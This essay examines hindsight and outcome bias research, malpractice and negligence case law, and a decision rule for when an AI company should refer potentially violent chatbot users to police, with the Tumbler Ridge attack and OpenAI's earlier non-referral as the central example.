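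The figure of 0.39 is the average d across 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004). Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. The two results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

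Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. The average effect for real events and case histories is therefore probably somewhat lower than 0.39. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, which doesn't fit the common idea that horror at a tragedy drives the bias.

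Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Even the lower part of that range could matter after a killing, when a small panel is judging and one changed vote decides the result.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed success. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave 890 people his task of ignoring a known outcome. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports an effect size of d = 0.60 for that study. In a second study, of 608 people, the same team repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgments about the future. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect size of d = 0.40 for that one.

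But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tried the same task with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled comparisons gave a d of only 0.12, with a printed margin of error (0.07 to 0.37) so lopsided that it may contain a misprint. FORRT lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but the two may well describe the same sample, because both looked at symptoms of depression and Pinto words the result almost exactly as Seda and colleagues do.

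One or two failed replications don't outweigh the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined, but they do suggest that the size of the effect varies a good deal with the material and the participants. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published, and only 12 of the 95 were unpublished. So it would be unwise to correct a critic's estimate by subtracting 10.8 points or any other average.

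The evidence for outcome bias looks stronger, though it comes from fewer studies. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. On the original scale from -3 to 3, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, an effect size of d = 1.10. When the patient himself had chosen the operation, the effect size was d = 0.77.

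These numbers are not directly comparable with 0.39. The hindsight studies mostly compare people who know an outcome with people who don't, whereas Aiyer and colleagues compared a good outcome with a bad one. Their study had no group without outcome information, so part of the gap may come from more favorable judgments after the good outcome rather than harsher judgments after the bad one.

Participants also disagreed more after the patient's death. The typical participant still thought the doctor had decided correctly, but the standard deviation of the ratings nearly doubled, from 0.84 to 1.55. The death seems to have turned some people sharply against the doctor without changing many others' opinions. Something similar may happen after a real tragedy, and the people who turn sharply against the decision may be the ones who write to newspapers.

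Most of the online participants thought that the outcome should count. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a person who openly judges by results is applying a standard, perhaps a bad one, rather than failing to meet a better one. But the participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings. Only 44 said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher when it had gone well (d = 0.64).

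### What people get wrong about the past

Researchers have separate ways of measuring the three forms of hindsight bias that Roese and Vohs distinguish.

In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

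Researchers measure inevitability, the sense that an event was bound to happen, by asking whether people agree with statements such as "no different outcome was possible". Roese and Vohs treat the three forms of hindsight bias as levels, with foreseeability, the sense that one could have known, at the top. Someone convinced that they saw an event coming will usually also think it had to happen, but the reverse doesn't follow. Roese and Vohs admit that the evidence for this arrangement is still sparse.

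The distinction matters because only foreseeability directly supports blame. A neighbor may feel that the shooter's life had been heading toward violence for years and still accept that a stranger reading her chats could not have foreseen it. The accusation against OpenAI also requires believing that its reviewers could have foreseen the violence.

### Why it is hard to go back

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately and naturally combine the outcome with everything else they know about an event, without noticing, and keep no separate memory of their earlier view. Telling them to ignore the outcome then does little good, because they would have to work out which of their present beliefs depend on it.

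Updating one's knowledge is mostly useful, but it may also distort memory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, an attempt to replicate work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), reports that the original team found people misremembered their own estimates even when they had learned only the true values for other objects of the same kind. People's estimates for new objects also improved. If the bias extends to judgments of violent users, an OpenAI reviewer who read about other attackers during the fall of 2025 could have started to misremember the June file before anyone had died in Tumbler Ridge.

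Learning an outcome also makes some memories easier to recall. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Linda Carli in which participants read about a romantic encounter that, for some of them, ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending. Critics who list a case's warning signs from memory may therefore include some that weren't in the file.

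People then connect what they remember into a story, and a good causal story makes the outcome look inevitable. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead understand that many causes can lead to many results, but people looking back focus on the one result that occurred and search for its causes. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backward from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the fire, the hospitalizations, the violent chats and the ban all seem in hindsight to lead to the attack. Someone looking ahead from the fire would have had to consider all the other people who have set fires, most of whom never shoot anyone.

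Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain the outcome. In several studies, participants asked for two reasons why the event happened showed more bias than those asked for ten. People seem to mistake the ease of finding two reasons for certainty, whereas someone struggling to find an eighth starts to doubt that the event was so predictable. Conversely, asking people to imagine two ways things could have gone differently reduces the bias, but asking for ten can strengthen it.

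Hindsight bias also has emotional causes. People dislike the idea that terrible events happen unpredictably, and those with a stronger need for control or certainty tend to show more of the bias. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, concluded that no single theory explains all the findings, probably because several processes are at work.

Outcome bias needs a partly different explanation, since it persists when people know the exact probability. Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision, so that a patient's death during surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger objection to operating. Attention explains at most part of the effect, because when they asked students how important various arguments were, the answers shifted in this way for doctors' decisions to operate but not for patients'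 decisions or for the cancer test.

Habit may explain more of the effect. In ordinary life we rarely know what a decision-maker knew, and a bad result is often a fair sign of a bad decision. People may keep judging decisions by their results even when they have all the relevant information and no longer need to. A few of the students had stranger reasons. One seemed to treat luck as a skill, and thought that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

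### When the bias grows, shrinks or reverses

A surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The public had such an explanation within about ten days of the Tumbler Ridge attack, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account.

Delay also makes the bias worse, because people forget details and keep a simplified summary. Researchers found this after the verdicts in the O. J. Simpson trial and the impeachment of President Clinton. Roese and Vohs suggest that people may look back most accurately within a few hours, once the first emotion has passed. But lawyers and ministers usually judge a monitor's decision months or years later.

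People can also remember accurately how their suspicion grew but misremember when. Fessel, Epstude and Roese had participants repeatedly estimate the likelihood of an outcome while they watched or read about a sequence of events, and later asked them to reconstruct those estimates. The participants remembered the pattern well but shifted all of it earlier. The sequences lasted less than a minute, so the finding may not extend to weeks of chats. If it does, someone who reads the shooter's logs from beginning to end could correctly identify what makes them frightening but still place the point where they recognized the danger before the June ban, when it actually came after.

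Presentation also affects the size of the bias. Roese and four colleagues showed people a traffic accident either as a computer animation or as text with a diagram, and the animation more than doubled the bias. A television reconstruction that shows the violent messages one after another might have a similar effect, because it leaves out the ordinary conversations between them.

Whether a bad outcome increases or reduces the bias may depend on who is judging. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 election, his disappointed supporters saw the defeat as more foreseeable than the winning side did. Other studies found that failure makes people say they could never have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs suggest that bystanders feel clever if they claim to have known, while people who were in control protect themselves by claiming that nobody could have. If this is right, the public will tend to overstate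 how foreseeable the attack was, and OpenAI's managers will tend to understate it. An investigator therefore can't assume that the managers' account is unbiased just because it shows no hindsight bias.

Evidence that expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that experts showed less bias, but Guilbault and colleagues later found no such relationship. Roese and Vohs think that experience helps where people get quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasters do, and helps much less in work such as clinical psychology. Reviewing flagged conversations is more like clinical psychology in this respect, because reviewers seldom learn what happened to the users they decided not to refer.

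### Do the findings apply to AI?

There is little direct evidence on AI. The experiments above tested only human judges, who assessed either other people's decisions or events that involved no decision. The results apply most naturally to the referral decision, because OpenAI's employees made it. It takes more guesswork to apply them to the software that chose which accounts those employees saw.

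Aiyer and colleagues' results suggest that the type of decision-maker matters. Their participants rated the doctor and the patient about equally when the operation succeeded (1.81 and 1.76), but after a death they rated the doctor 0.45 and the patient 0.90. A company whose decisions affect public safety is more like the doctor, so its ratings may also fall more after a bad outcome. A classifier is not much like either. People might forgive software because they don't expect it to have a doctor's intuition, or they might judge it more harshly because they expect a machine not to make mistakes. To find out, researchers could describe one user, one risk score and one threshold, and vary only whether software or an employee dismissed the case and whether the user later attacked someone.

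If companies use language models to review old cases, it is reasonable to suspect that the models' assessments will shift when the case file mentions a killing. Models learn from human writing, and much of the writing about disasters is by people who knew the outcome. But the human experiments can't show whether models' assessments do shift, or by how much.

A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because a researcher can submit the same file with and without the ending in separate sessions. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, who remembered their first answers, the model would give its second answer without access to its first. The test would need obscure or invented files rather than famous cases, because a model trained on news from 2026 might identify the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages even after the researcher had deleted every reference to the attack.

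## How do malpractice reviewers and juries judge a decision that ended badly?

Doctors and courts have judged decisions that ended badly for much longer than AI companies. When a patient dies, other doctors may read the chart and decide whether the care was good enough. If the family sues, jurors with no medical training may have to decide this too. Researchers have tested both groups, sometimes with cases that closely resemble a referral decision.

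### Doctors reviewing doctors

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

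The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed the injury in a case from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. People sometimes quote the first figure as 31 percent, which can understate the drop. For example, a fall from 60% to 29% is 31 points, but reviewers then approve of the care only about half as often.

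All these patients had been harmed, so the reviewers were comparing bad outcomes with worse ones. A comparison with successful operations might have shown an even larger gap. The reviewers also relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice instead of a checklist, which probably gave the outcome more influence on their judgments.

Doctors also overestimate how easily a colleague could have reached the right diagnosis. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an experiment in which Neal Dawson and colleagues gave physicians and medical students four cases, each with five possible diagnoses. Of those who didn't know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it first, compared with 50% of those who knew it but were asked to answer as if they didn't.

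*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024) asked 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, to rate the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings in three cases but made no difference in the fourth, a headache case written as an example of excellent care. This is only one case, but perhaps a bad outcome hurts the ratings of debatable decisions more than those of plainly good ones. OpenAI's June decision sounds debatable, since about a dozen employees discussed it.

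### Tumors that appear on the second look

In the 1970s, the Mayo Lung Project screened male smokers for lung cancer with chest X-rays every four months. Researchers later reviewed the X-rays for 50 cancers the project had found in the outer part of the lung. They found that 90% of these cancers were visible on at least one earlier X-ray.

The radiologists missed nine cancers out of ten, but a commentary in BMJ, the British medical journal, argues that some of these misses, perhaps most, were "impossible errors" rather than carelessness, because only someone who already knew where the cancer was could have spotted it. A chest X-ray shows ribs, blood vessels and the heart on top of one another, and a small tumor can look like any of a dozen harmless shadows. The first radiologist has to judge every shadow, while one looking back after the diagnosis has to check only the spot where the cancer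 was found.

Knowing where a lesion is may change what radiologists see as well as what they conclude. Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'* reports on a mammography study suggesting that no radiologist could find certain lesions at first glance. Maryellen Giger, editor of the journal that published the study, said lesions found "in hindsight" on old mammograms partly reflect this visual effect and not only errors of decision.

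But some misses are real failures. AuntMinnie's *UK group finds high miss rate for lung cancers on chest x-rays* describes a British study, led by Devaki Gnananandha, of old chest films from 44 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. A supervising radiologist who knew about the final lesion considered 24 of the films suspicious. In 17 of those cases, nobody had reported a possible cancer. In the other seven, the original radiologist had correctly reported the abnormality, but nobody had followed it up properly. Hindsight can't explain those seven failures, because the warning was already in the patients' files.

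Jurors find it hard to excuse an error that they can now see for themselves. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) summarizes a lawsuit over a missed cancer that the radiologist Leonard Berlin described in 2000. The defense argued that nobody could have read the film correctly without knowing where the cancer was, and that radiologists who claimed otherwise were showing hindsight bias. The plaintiff won more than $800,000. The jury may have been right, since radiologists do make careless mistakes, but once a lawyer has pointed out the tumor, jurors can no longer see the film as they would have without that knowledge.

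### What a chat log shares with an X-ray

Anyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats today is in the second radiologist's position. They know which of hundreds of millions of users became a killer and know to look for the messages about guns.

OpenAI's reviewers had some of this help in June 2025. The software had already flagged the account, and the flag presumably led them to particular messages. They also discussed what they found, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumor may never have noticed the shadow. In that respect, their case is more like the seven British films, where somebody saw the abnormality and the only question is whether the follow-up was good enough. An invisible tumor is a better analogy for accounts the software never flagged.

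Reviewers also had to interpret the messages they found. Doctors can take a tissue sample to learn whether a shadow is cancer, but reviewers have no such test for a violent message. Even if the anger is real, the message may come from someone who will never hurt anybody. As with the fired man's question about offices, hindsight probably affects how people interpret chats more than it affects what they notice.

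*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence officers based on the October 1973 war, which began with a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria. Most Israelis regard the failure to predict the attack as a gross error, since the warning signs were there. In the exercise, trainees read reports very similar to those available before the war, changed just enough to hide their origin, and estimate the chance of an attack. According to Gordon, they fail to predict the war year after year. This evidence is anecdotal, since Gordon heard it from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures. Trainees may also do worse than the experienced analysts of 1973 should have done.

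Reviewers also see a skewed sample of cases. Lehner and Yeo point out that a missed diagnosis routinely leads to a review of the patient's care, but nobody has much reason to review a correct diagnosis. Someone who reads only killers' files will find alarming messages in many of them and may never learn how often the same messages appear in the files of people who did nothing violent.

### What counts as negligence

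A plaintiff suing for negligence in the United States must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed them. Breach is an ex ante question because it depends on what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury.

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a defendant who did not take a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution was less than the probability of an injury without it multiplied by the size of the loss. Jurors can usually get the burden and the loss from documents and witnesses, but they have to estimate the probability as it looked before the accident, even though they know the accident happened.

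Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage. The recording explained that, by Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

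One group heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other two groups heard a trial. The city had not hired anyone, a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and the flooded bakery next door was suing the city. Actors played the same six witnesses in both versions and used nearly the same words. The judge also warned one of the trial groups about hindsight and asked its members to think of all the ways events could have gone differently.

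| What participants heard | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| A planning hearing, before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| A trial, after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| A trial with a warning about hindsight | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Most people who knew about the flood therefore condemned a choice that three quarters of the planning group had made. The evidence offered the planners some support, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years (about 8%) and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

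It is less clear which bias was at work. The trial groups gave higher probabilities overall, as hindsight bias would predict. But people who reached the same decision gave similar numbers whether or not they knew about the flood. Those who favored the operator put the yearly chance of a flood at 15.9% on average in the planning group and 17.8% in the trial groups, while the rest put it at 7.0% and 6.5%. Some participants may have decided whom to blame and then picked a number above or below 10% to match, which would be closer to outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their data can't rule this out, though they still think hindsight bias drove the verdicts.

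The experiment was also easier on the bakery than a real trial would have been, because nobody told the participants that the bakery, as the plaintiff, had the burden of proof. Each student decided alone, and nobody knows whether discussion among jurors would have weakened the effect.

Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that people underestimate disasters that have not happened yet. If so, the trial groups could have judged the risk from the river more accurately. The verdict would still be unfair, because it would hold the city to a standard that looked unreasonable to sensible people at the time. But such underestimation would matter a great deal to a company choosing a threshold, since its staff could be underestimating the risk of a killing for the same reason.

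Other warnings may work even though the judge's failed. Peters describes a 1998 experiment by Stallard and Worthington in which knowing the outcome raised the share of mock jurors who found negligence from 29% to 57%, almost the same jump as in Duluth. When the defense lawyer urged jurors who knew the outcome not to second-guess the defendants like "Monday-morning quarterbacks," the share was 37%. Lowe and Reckers asked potential jurors to judge an auditor whose client had gone bankrupt. Having them estimate the chances of better outcomes, and think of one themselves, removed about two thirds of the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants only had to imagine alternatives, and some may not have done so.

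Replacing jurors with judges would not eliminate hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes research that also found the bias in judges' negligence decisions.

### Therapists and violent patients

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

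Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist should have determined this by the standards of the profession. The court's 1974 ruling had described a duty to warn, but the 1976 duty is broader. Depending on the facts, a therapist might have to warn the victim, call the police or do something else.

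The judges let therapists use their own judgment within the range of reasonable professional opinion, and added that "proof, aided by hindsight," of a wrong judgment would not be enough to show negligence. California later passed a statute limiting therapists' liability to cases in which the patient had communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

The judges did not have to decide whether Poddar's therapists should have seen the danger, because the complaint alleged that they did see it. This distinction could matter to the pending suits over Tumbler Ridge. The case looks more like Tarasoff if OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people, as the plaintiffs allege. Otherwise, the plaintiffs would have to show that the investigators should have found one, and hindsight can distort that judgment the most. Unlike people who review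 chatbot conversations, therapists have also met the person they are assessing and belong to a long-established profession with standards for assessment.

LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents written cases about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. Some participants read that the patient became violent, some read that the patient did not, and the rest read nothing about the outcome. Those who read about violence rated it as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and they were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

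This is the closest human parallel to a referral decision, because the participants judged someone who had assessed another person's dangerousness. LaBine and LaBine considered their results consistent with Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's estimate that the bias may change 18% to 27% of decisions in unfamiliar tasks. That range comes from other experiments, so it doesn't measure how many participants changed their minds about these therapists.

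According to Peters, the therapist in the study had already taken some precautions, such as alerting the police, but participants who knew about the violence were still more likely to think she should have done more. If people judge AI companies the same way, a company that refers a user to the police may still be blamed after an attack, perhaps for waiting too long or not calling back.

Real courts have reached some surprising conclusions about what therapists could foresee. In *Davis v. Lhim* (1983), a Michigan case that LaBine and LaBine discuss, a patient fatally shot his mother as she tried to stop him from firing a shotgun in his aunt's home. The only sign that he might endanger her was a two-year-old emergency room note that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". An appeals court still found that she was a foreseeable victim. Michigan's supreme court later overturned the judgment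 because the psychiatrist, a state employee, had governmental immunity.

In another case, about as much time passed between the decision and the violence as in Tumbler Ridge. *Psychiatric Malpractice Case Analysis* opens with Wendell Williamson, who stopped taking his antipsychotic medication shortly after his last session with a psychiatrist, Dr. Liptzin. Eight months later, his delusions fully returned, and he shot two strangers dead in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He then sued Liptzin for negligent treatment. A jury awarded him $500,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, largely because Liptzin could not have foreseen the shootings.

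### Custom and business judgment

Courts can reduce the influence of hindsight by judging the defendant against a standard that existed before the injury. In most malpractice cases, that standard is what competent members of the profession customarily do. A juror then decides whether the doctor followed normal practice, which is easier to do without thinking about the outcome than deciding whether the practice was wise. Peters reports that Rachlinski wanted courts to rely on custom in more fields for this reason.

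The drawback of relying on custom is that a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Their owner could say that most tugs had no radio, but Judge Hand replied that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Outside professional malpractice, following custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. By 1999, according to Peters, courts were slowly giving up their deference to medical custom too.

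There are good reasons not to defer to AI companies' current referral practices. Rachlinski himself accepts that an industry's customs may be inadequate when sellers cannot easily bargain with the people they injure, or when one side knows much more than the other. Both problems apply here. The children in Tumbler Ridge had no contract with OpenAI, and the public could not see its referral criteria. The custom would also come from a handful of companies, all of which save money and avoid complaints by referring fewer users. A company that follows only its own internal threshold is not following an industry custom, even if it applies the threshold consistently.

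Corporate law uses a more forgiving test. Under the business judgment rule, judges generally do not second-guess company directors who acted in good faith, informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest. Peters notes that the psychologist Hal Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar standard for doctors but decided against it.

OpenAI could not simply invoke the business judgment rule against the families. The rule mainly protects directors from suits by or on behalf of their own shareholders, who chose to invest, and it does not excuse a company for negligently injuring outsiders. But its conditions are useful for judging the June decision because none of them depends on the attack. Investigators could find out whether the decision-makers had read the whole file and whether anyone with a stake in OpenAI's public image took part.

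Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested in 1998 that jurors should decide which choice was right before learning which one the defendant made. As Peters explains, this works only if either choice could have led to a lawsuit. One of their examples is a food plant that can treat its waste with a chemical that reduces the risk of infection but raises the risk of cancer. The method could suit a referral decision well. Officers might injure a harmless user during a home visit, or an unreported dangerous user might kill someone, and jurors who saw only the file would not know which had happened. It would hardly work for Tumbler Ridge, though, because any juror who had followed the news would recognize the case.

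### Later precautions and Rule 407

Defendants often improve their safety measures after an accident, and plaintiffs would like to use the improvement as evidence of fault. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if a later measure would have made the injury less likely, a plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. A judge may admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, showing that the precaution was feasible.

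One reason for the rule is that companies might hesitate to fix a danger if the repair would make them lose the lawsuit. The other is that an improvement proves little about earlier fault. The committee that drafted the rule quoted an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

O'Leary's letter of February 2026 contains the kind of evidence Rule 407 covers. She described looser referral criteria and wrote that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. Whether jurors could hear this depends on several factors.

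Whether the new criteria are admissible depends first on when they took effect. Rule 407 covers only measures that a defendant takes after the injury, which here means after February 10, 2026, regardless of when OpenAI made its original decision. If OpenAI loosened its criteria in the fall of 2025, months after the ban, Rule 407 would not exclude them. The judge could still exclude them under another rule if they were much more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. If the looser criteria took effect only after the attack, the families generally could not use them to prove that the old ones were negligent.

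Even then, OpenAI's own defense could make the new criteria admissible. If OpenAI argued that reviewers could not apply a test without a named target or date, the families could offer the new criteria to show that reviewers can. They could not make this argument if OpenAI conceded that a looser test was feasible. The families might also use the criteria to contradict a witness who testified that the June threshold was the best anyone could have devised. Judges tend to be cautious about allowing this, because almost any defense of an old practice conflicts a little with a new one, and a broad exception would leave nothing of the rule.

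The statement that OpenAI would now report the account is harder to classify. Changing the criteria is a measure, but comparing an old file with the new criteria is closer to an investigation. Many federal courts have allowed evidence of investigations done after an accident because an analysis doesn't by itself make anything safer. The families could argue that O'Leary's sentence is an admission about the file, and OpenAI could reply that the sentence only describes what the new measure does. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

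Rule 407 would no longer apply if the cases moved to British Columbia, as OpenAI has asked, because Canadian courts use their own rules of evidence.

### Do juries punish doctors for bad luck?

*Juries and Medical Malpractice Claims* (Vidmar, 2009) reports that doctors win about three out of four malpractice trials. One might expect them to lose most of these trials if hindsight bias were as powerful in court as it is in experiments. The paper also reports that jurors' verdicts on negligence roughly match the assessments of medical experts and judges.

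*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) gives the most detailed figures. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers for the study. Plaintiffs won 21% of the cases that went to a verdict. They won 9% when the reviewers found no medical error and 43% when the reviewers found one. Counting settlements as well, insurers paid nothing despite an error in 16% of claims and paid without an error in 10%.

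*Doctors & Juries* (Peters, 2007), a review of three decades of research, similarly found that doctors won nearly all the cases that independent reviewers thought they should win, and about half of those the reviewers thought they should lose.

These results make it hard to believe that jurors routinely punish doctors for bad luck. But they don't show that hindsight has no effect, because win rates also depend on which cases go to trial. A researcher told I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for internists, that the cases that reached a jury were presumably ones the insurer felt it was very likely to win. Doctors might win even more of these cases if jurors didn't know how the patient fared. Only an experiment that changes the patient's outcome and nothing else about the case can measure that effect.

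The comparison with expert reviewers is also weakened because Studdert and colleagues' reviewers knew what had happened to the patients, about a quarter of whom had died, and how the lawsuits had ended. The researchers told them to ignore the lawsuits' results, but experiments give little reason to expect this instruction to work. If jurors and reviewers share a bias, they can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers also agreed with each other least about missed or delayed diagnoses, the type of claim most like a missed referral. Their agreement on those claims was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for surgery.

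Peters argues more broadly that hindsight is only one of many influences on a trial. Jurors may distrust a plaintiff's motives, and injured people face obstacles in bringing a claim. These advantages for defendants may already cancel out the effect of hindsight. If so, correcting only the bias that helps plaintiffs could make verdicts less accurate overall. Peters therefore prefers to test more even-handed reforms, such as separate trials for liability and damages, before protecting defendants who followed industry custom.

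An AI company would probably not do as well with juries as doctors do. Peters found that jurors sympathize more with doctors than with the patients who sue them, but they probably would not feel the same way about a technology company. They are also unlikely to be very suspicious of the motives of parents whose children died at school.

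## How should a threshold for a rare catastrophe be chosen beforehand?

Before anyone gets hurt, an AI company can weigh burden, probability and loss to decide how dangerous a user must seem for it to call the police. Jurors weigh these factors in much the same way when they apply Judge Hand's formula after an accident.

### The decision rule

Suppose a reviewer thinks the probability that the fired man will attack someone is p. Let C be the harm done by a needless referral, such as officers questioning a harmless man in front of his neighbors. Let B be the harm done by an attack, and q the probability that a referral would prevent it.

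If the company does nothing, the expected harm is pB. If it refers him, an attack may still happen, so an expected harm of p(1 − q)B remains. There is also a probability of 1 − p that he is harmless, which adds an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Referring him is the better choice when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds that cost:

pqB > (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the threshold, t:

p > t, where t = C / (C + qB)

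Suppose, using invented values, that a needless referral does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 1,000 units, and a referral prevents one attack in four. Referring a real attacker then prevents 250 units of harm on average, so t is 1/251, or about 0.4%. With these values, the company should call the police about a man who has a 99% chance of being harmless, because his 1% chance of being an attacker is above t.

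OpenAI's April 2026 policy uses the phrase "imminent and credible", which few people would apply to a risk of one in 250. If the invented values are even roughly right, a reviewer who reads the phrase literally will refer too few people. OpenAI also uses unpublished "structured criteria", which may set a lower threshold than the phrase implies.

The rule doesn't include imminence, since an attack next spring does as much harm as one tonight. Imminence can still matter indirectly, because police can do more about a plan for tonight, which raises q, and a reviewer can probably better predict what will happen tonight than next spring.

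The rule gives a different threshold for each action, because the harm from a mistake differs. ChatGPT directs users in distress to crisis services, which does almost no harm if the user is fine, so the threshold for that should be very low. OpenAI notifies parents in rare cases when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Both are more intrusive than a helpline number but much less intrusive than a police visit.

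The psychiatrists Large and Nielssen (2013) extend this reasoning in *Look back in anger*. They argue that an intervention for high-risk patients must be effective and benign enough to justify giving it to the many who would never have harmed anyone. But if it is that benign, doctors should offer it to "low-risk" patients too, which makes risk assessment unnecessary. Police referral is far less benign, so a company still has to choose a threshold for it.

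### An invented year of monitoring

In this invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users in a year, and 20 of them will go on to carry out an attack. The monitor sends 10,000 accounts to human review, including 10 that belong to future attackers. Under threshold A, the company refers 200 accounts to the police, including 4 that belong to future attackers.

| Group | Accounts | Future attackers | Chance that a user in the group will attack |
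|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 5 million |
| Never reviewed | 99,990,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Reviewed but not referred | 9,800 | 6 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Referred | 200 | 4 | 1 in 50 |

The figure of 200 referrals a year is invented and isn't based on Rijo's reported count of over 200 in a single quarter. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin. If the report includes the number of accounts that reach human review, outsiders could replace at least one of the invented figures with a real one.

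The positive predictive value of a referral is 2%, so 98% of referrals are false alarms. The monitor is still very good for so low a base rate, because a user it refers is 100,000 times as likely to attack as the average user.

The referrals are worth making despite the false alarms. The 196 needless ones do 196 units of harm. The other four prevent one attack on average, because each has a one in four chance of success, and preventing an attack does 1,000 units of good. The company therefore does 804 units more good than harm. This calculation resembles a measure called net benefit.

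On average, 19 of the 20 attacks still happen that year. In three of them, the company had told the police, who failed to stop the attacker. In ten, no reviewer had seen the account. In the remaining six, employees had read the attacker's messages and decided not to report them. So nearly a third of the attacks would lead to a headline much like the one about Tumbler Ridge, even though the company chose its threshold sensibly and nobody misapplied it.

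The decision not to refer those six looks indefensible only after someone has identified them. At the time of the decision, they were six unknown people among 9,800, with an average risk of about 0.06%. Referring the whole group would prevent one or two attacks, worth 1,500 units on average, but send the police to 9,794 harmless people. A looser threshold B would catch some of the six, but only by adding false alarms.

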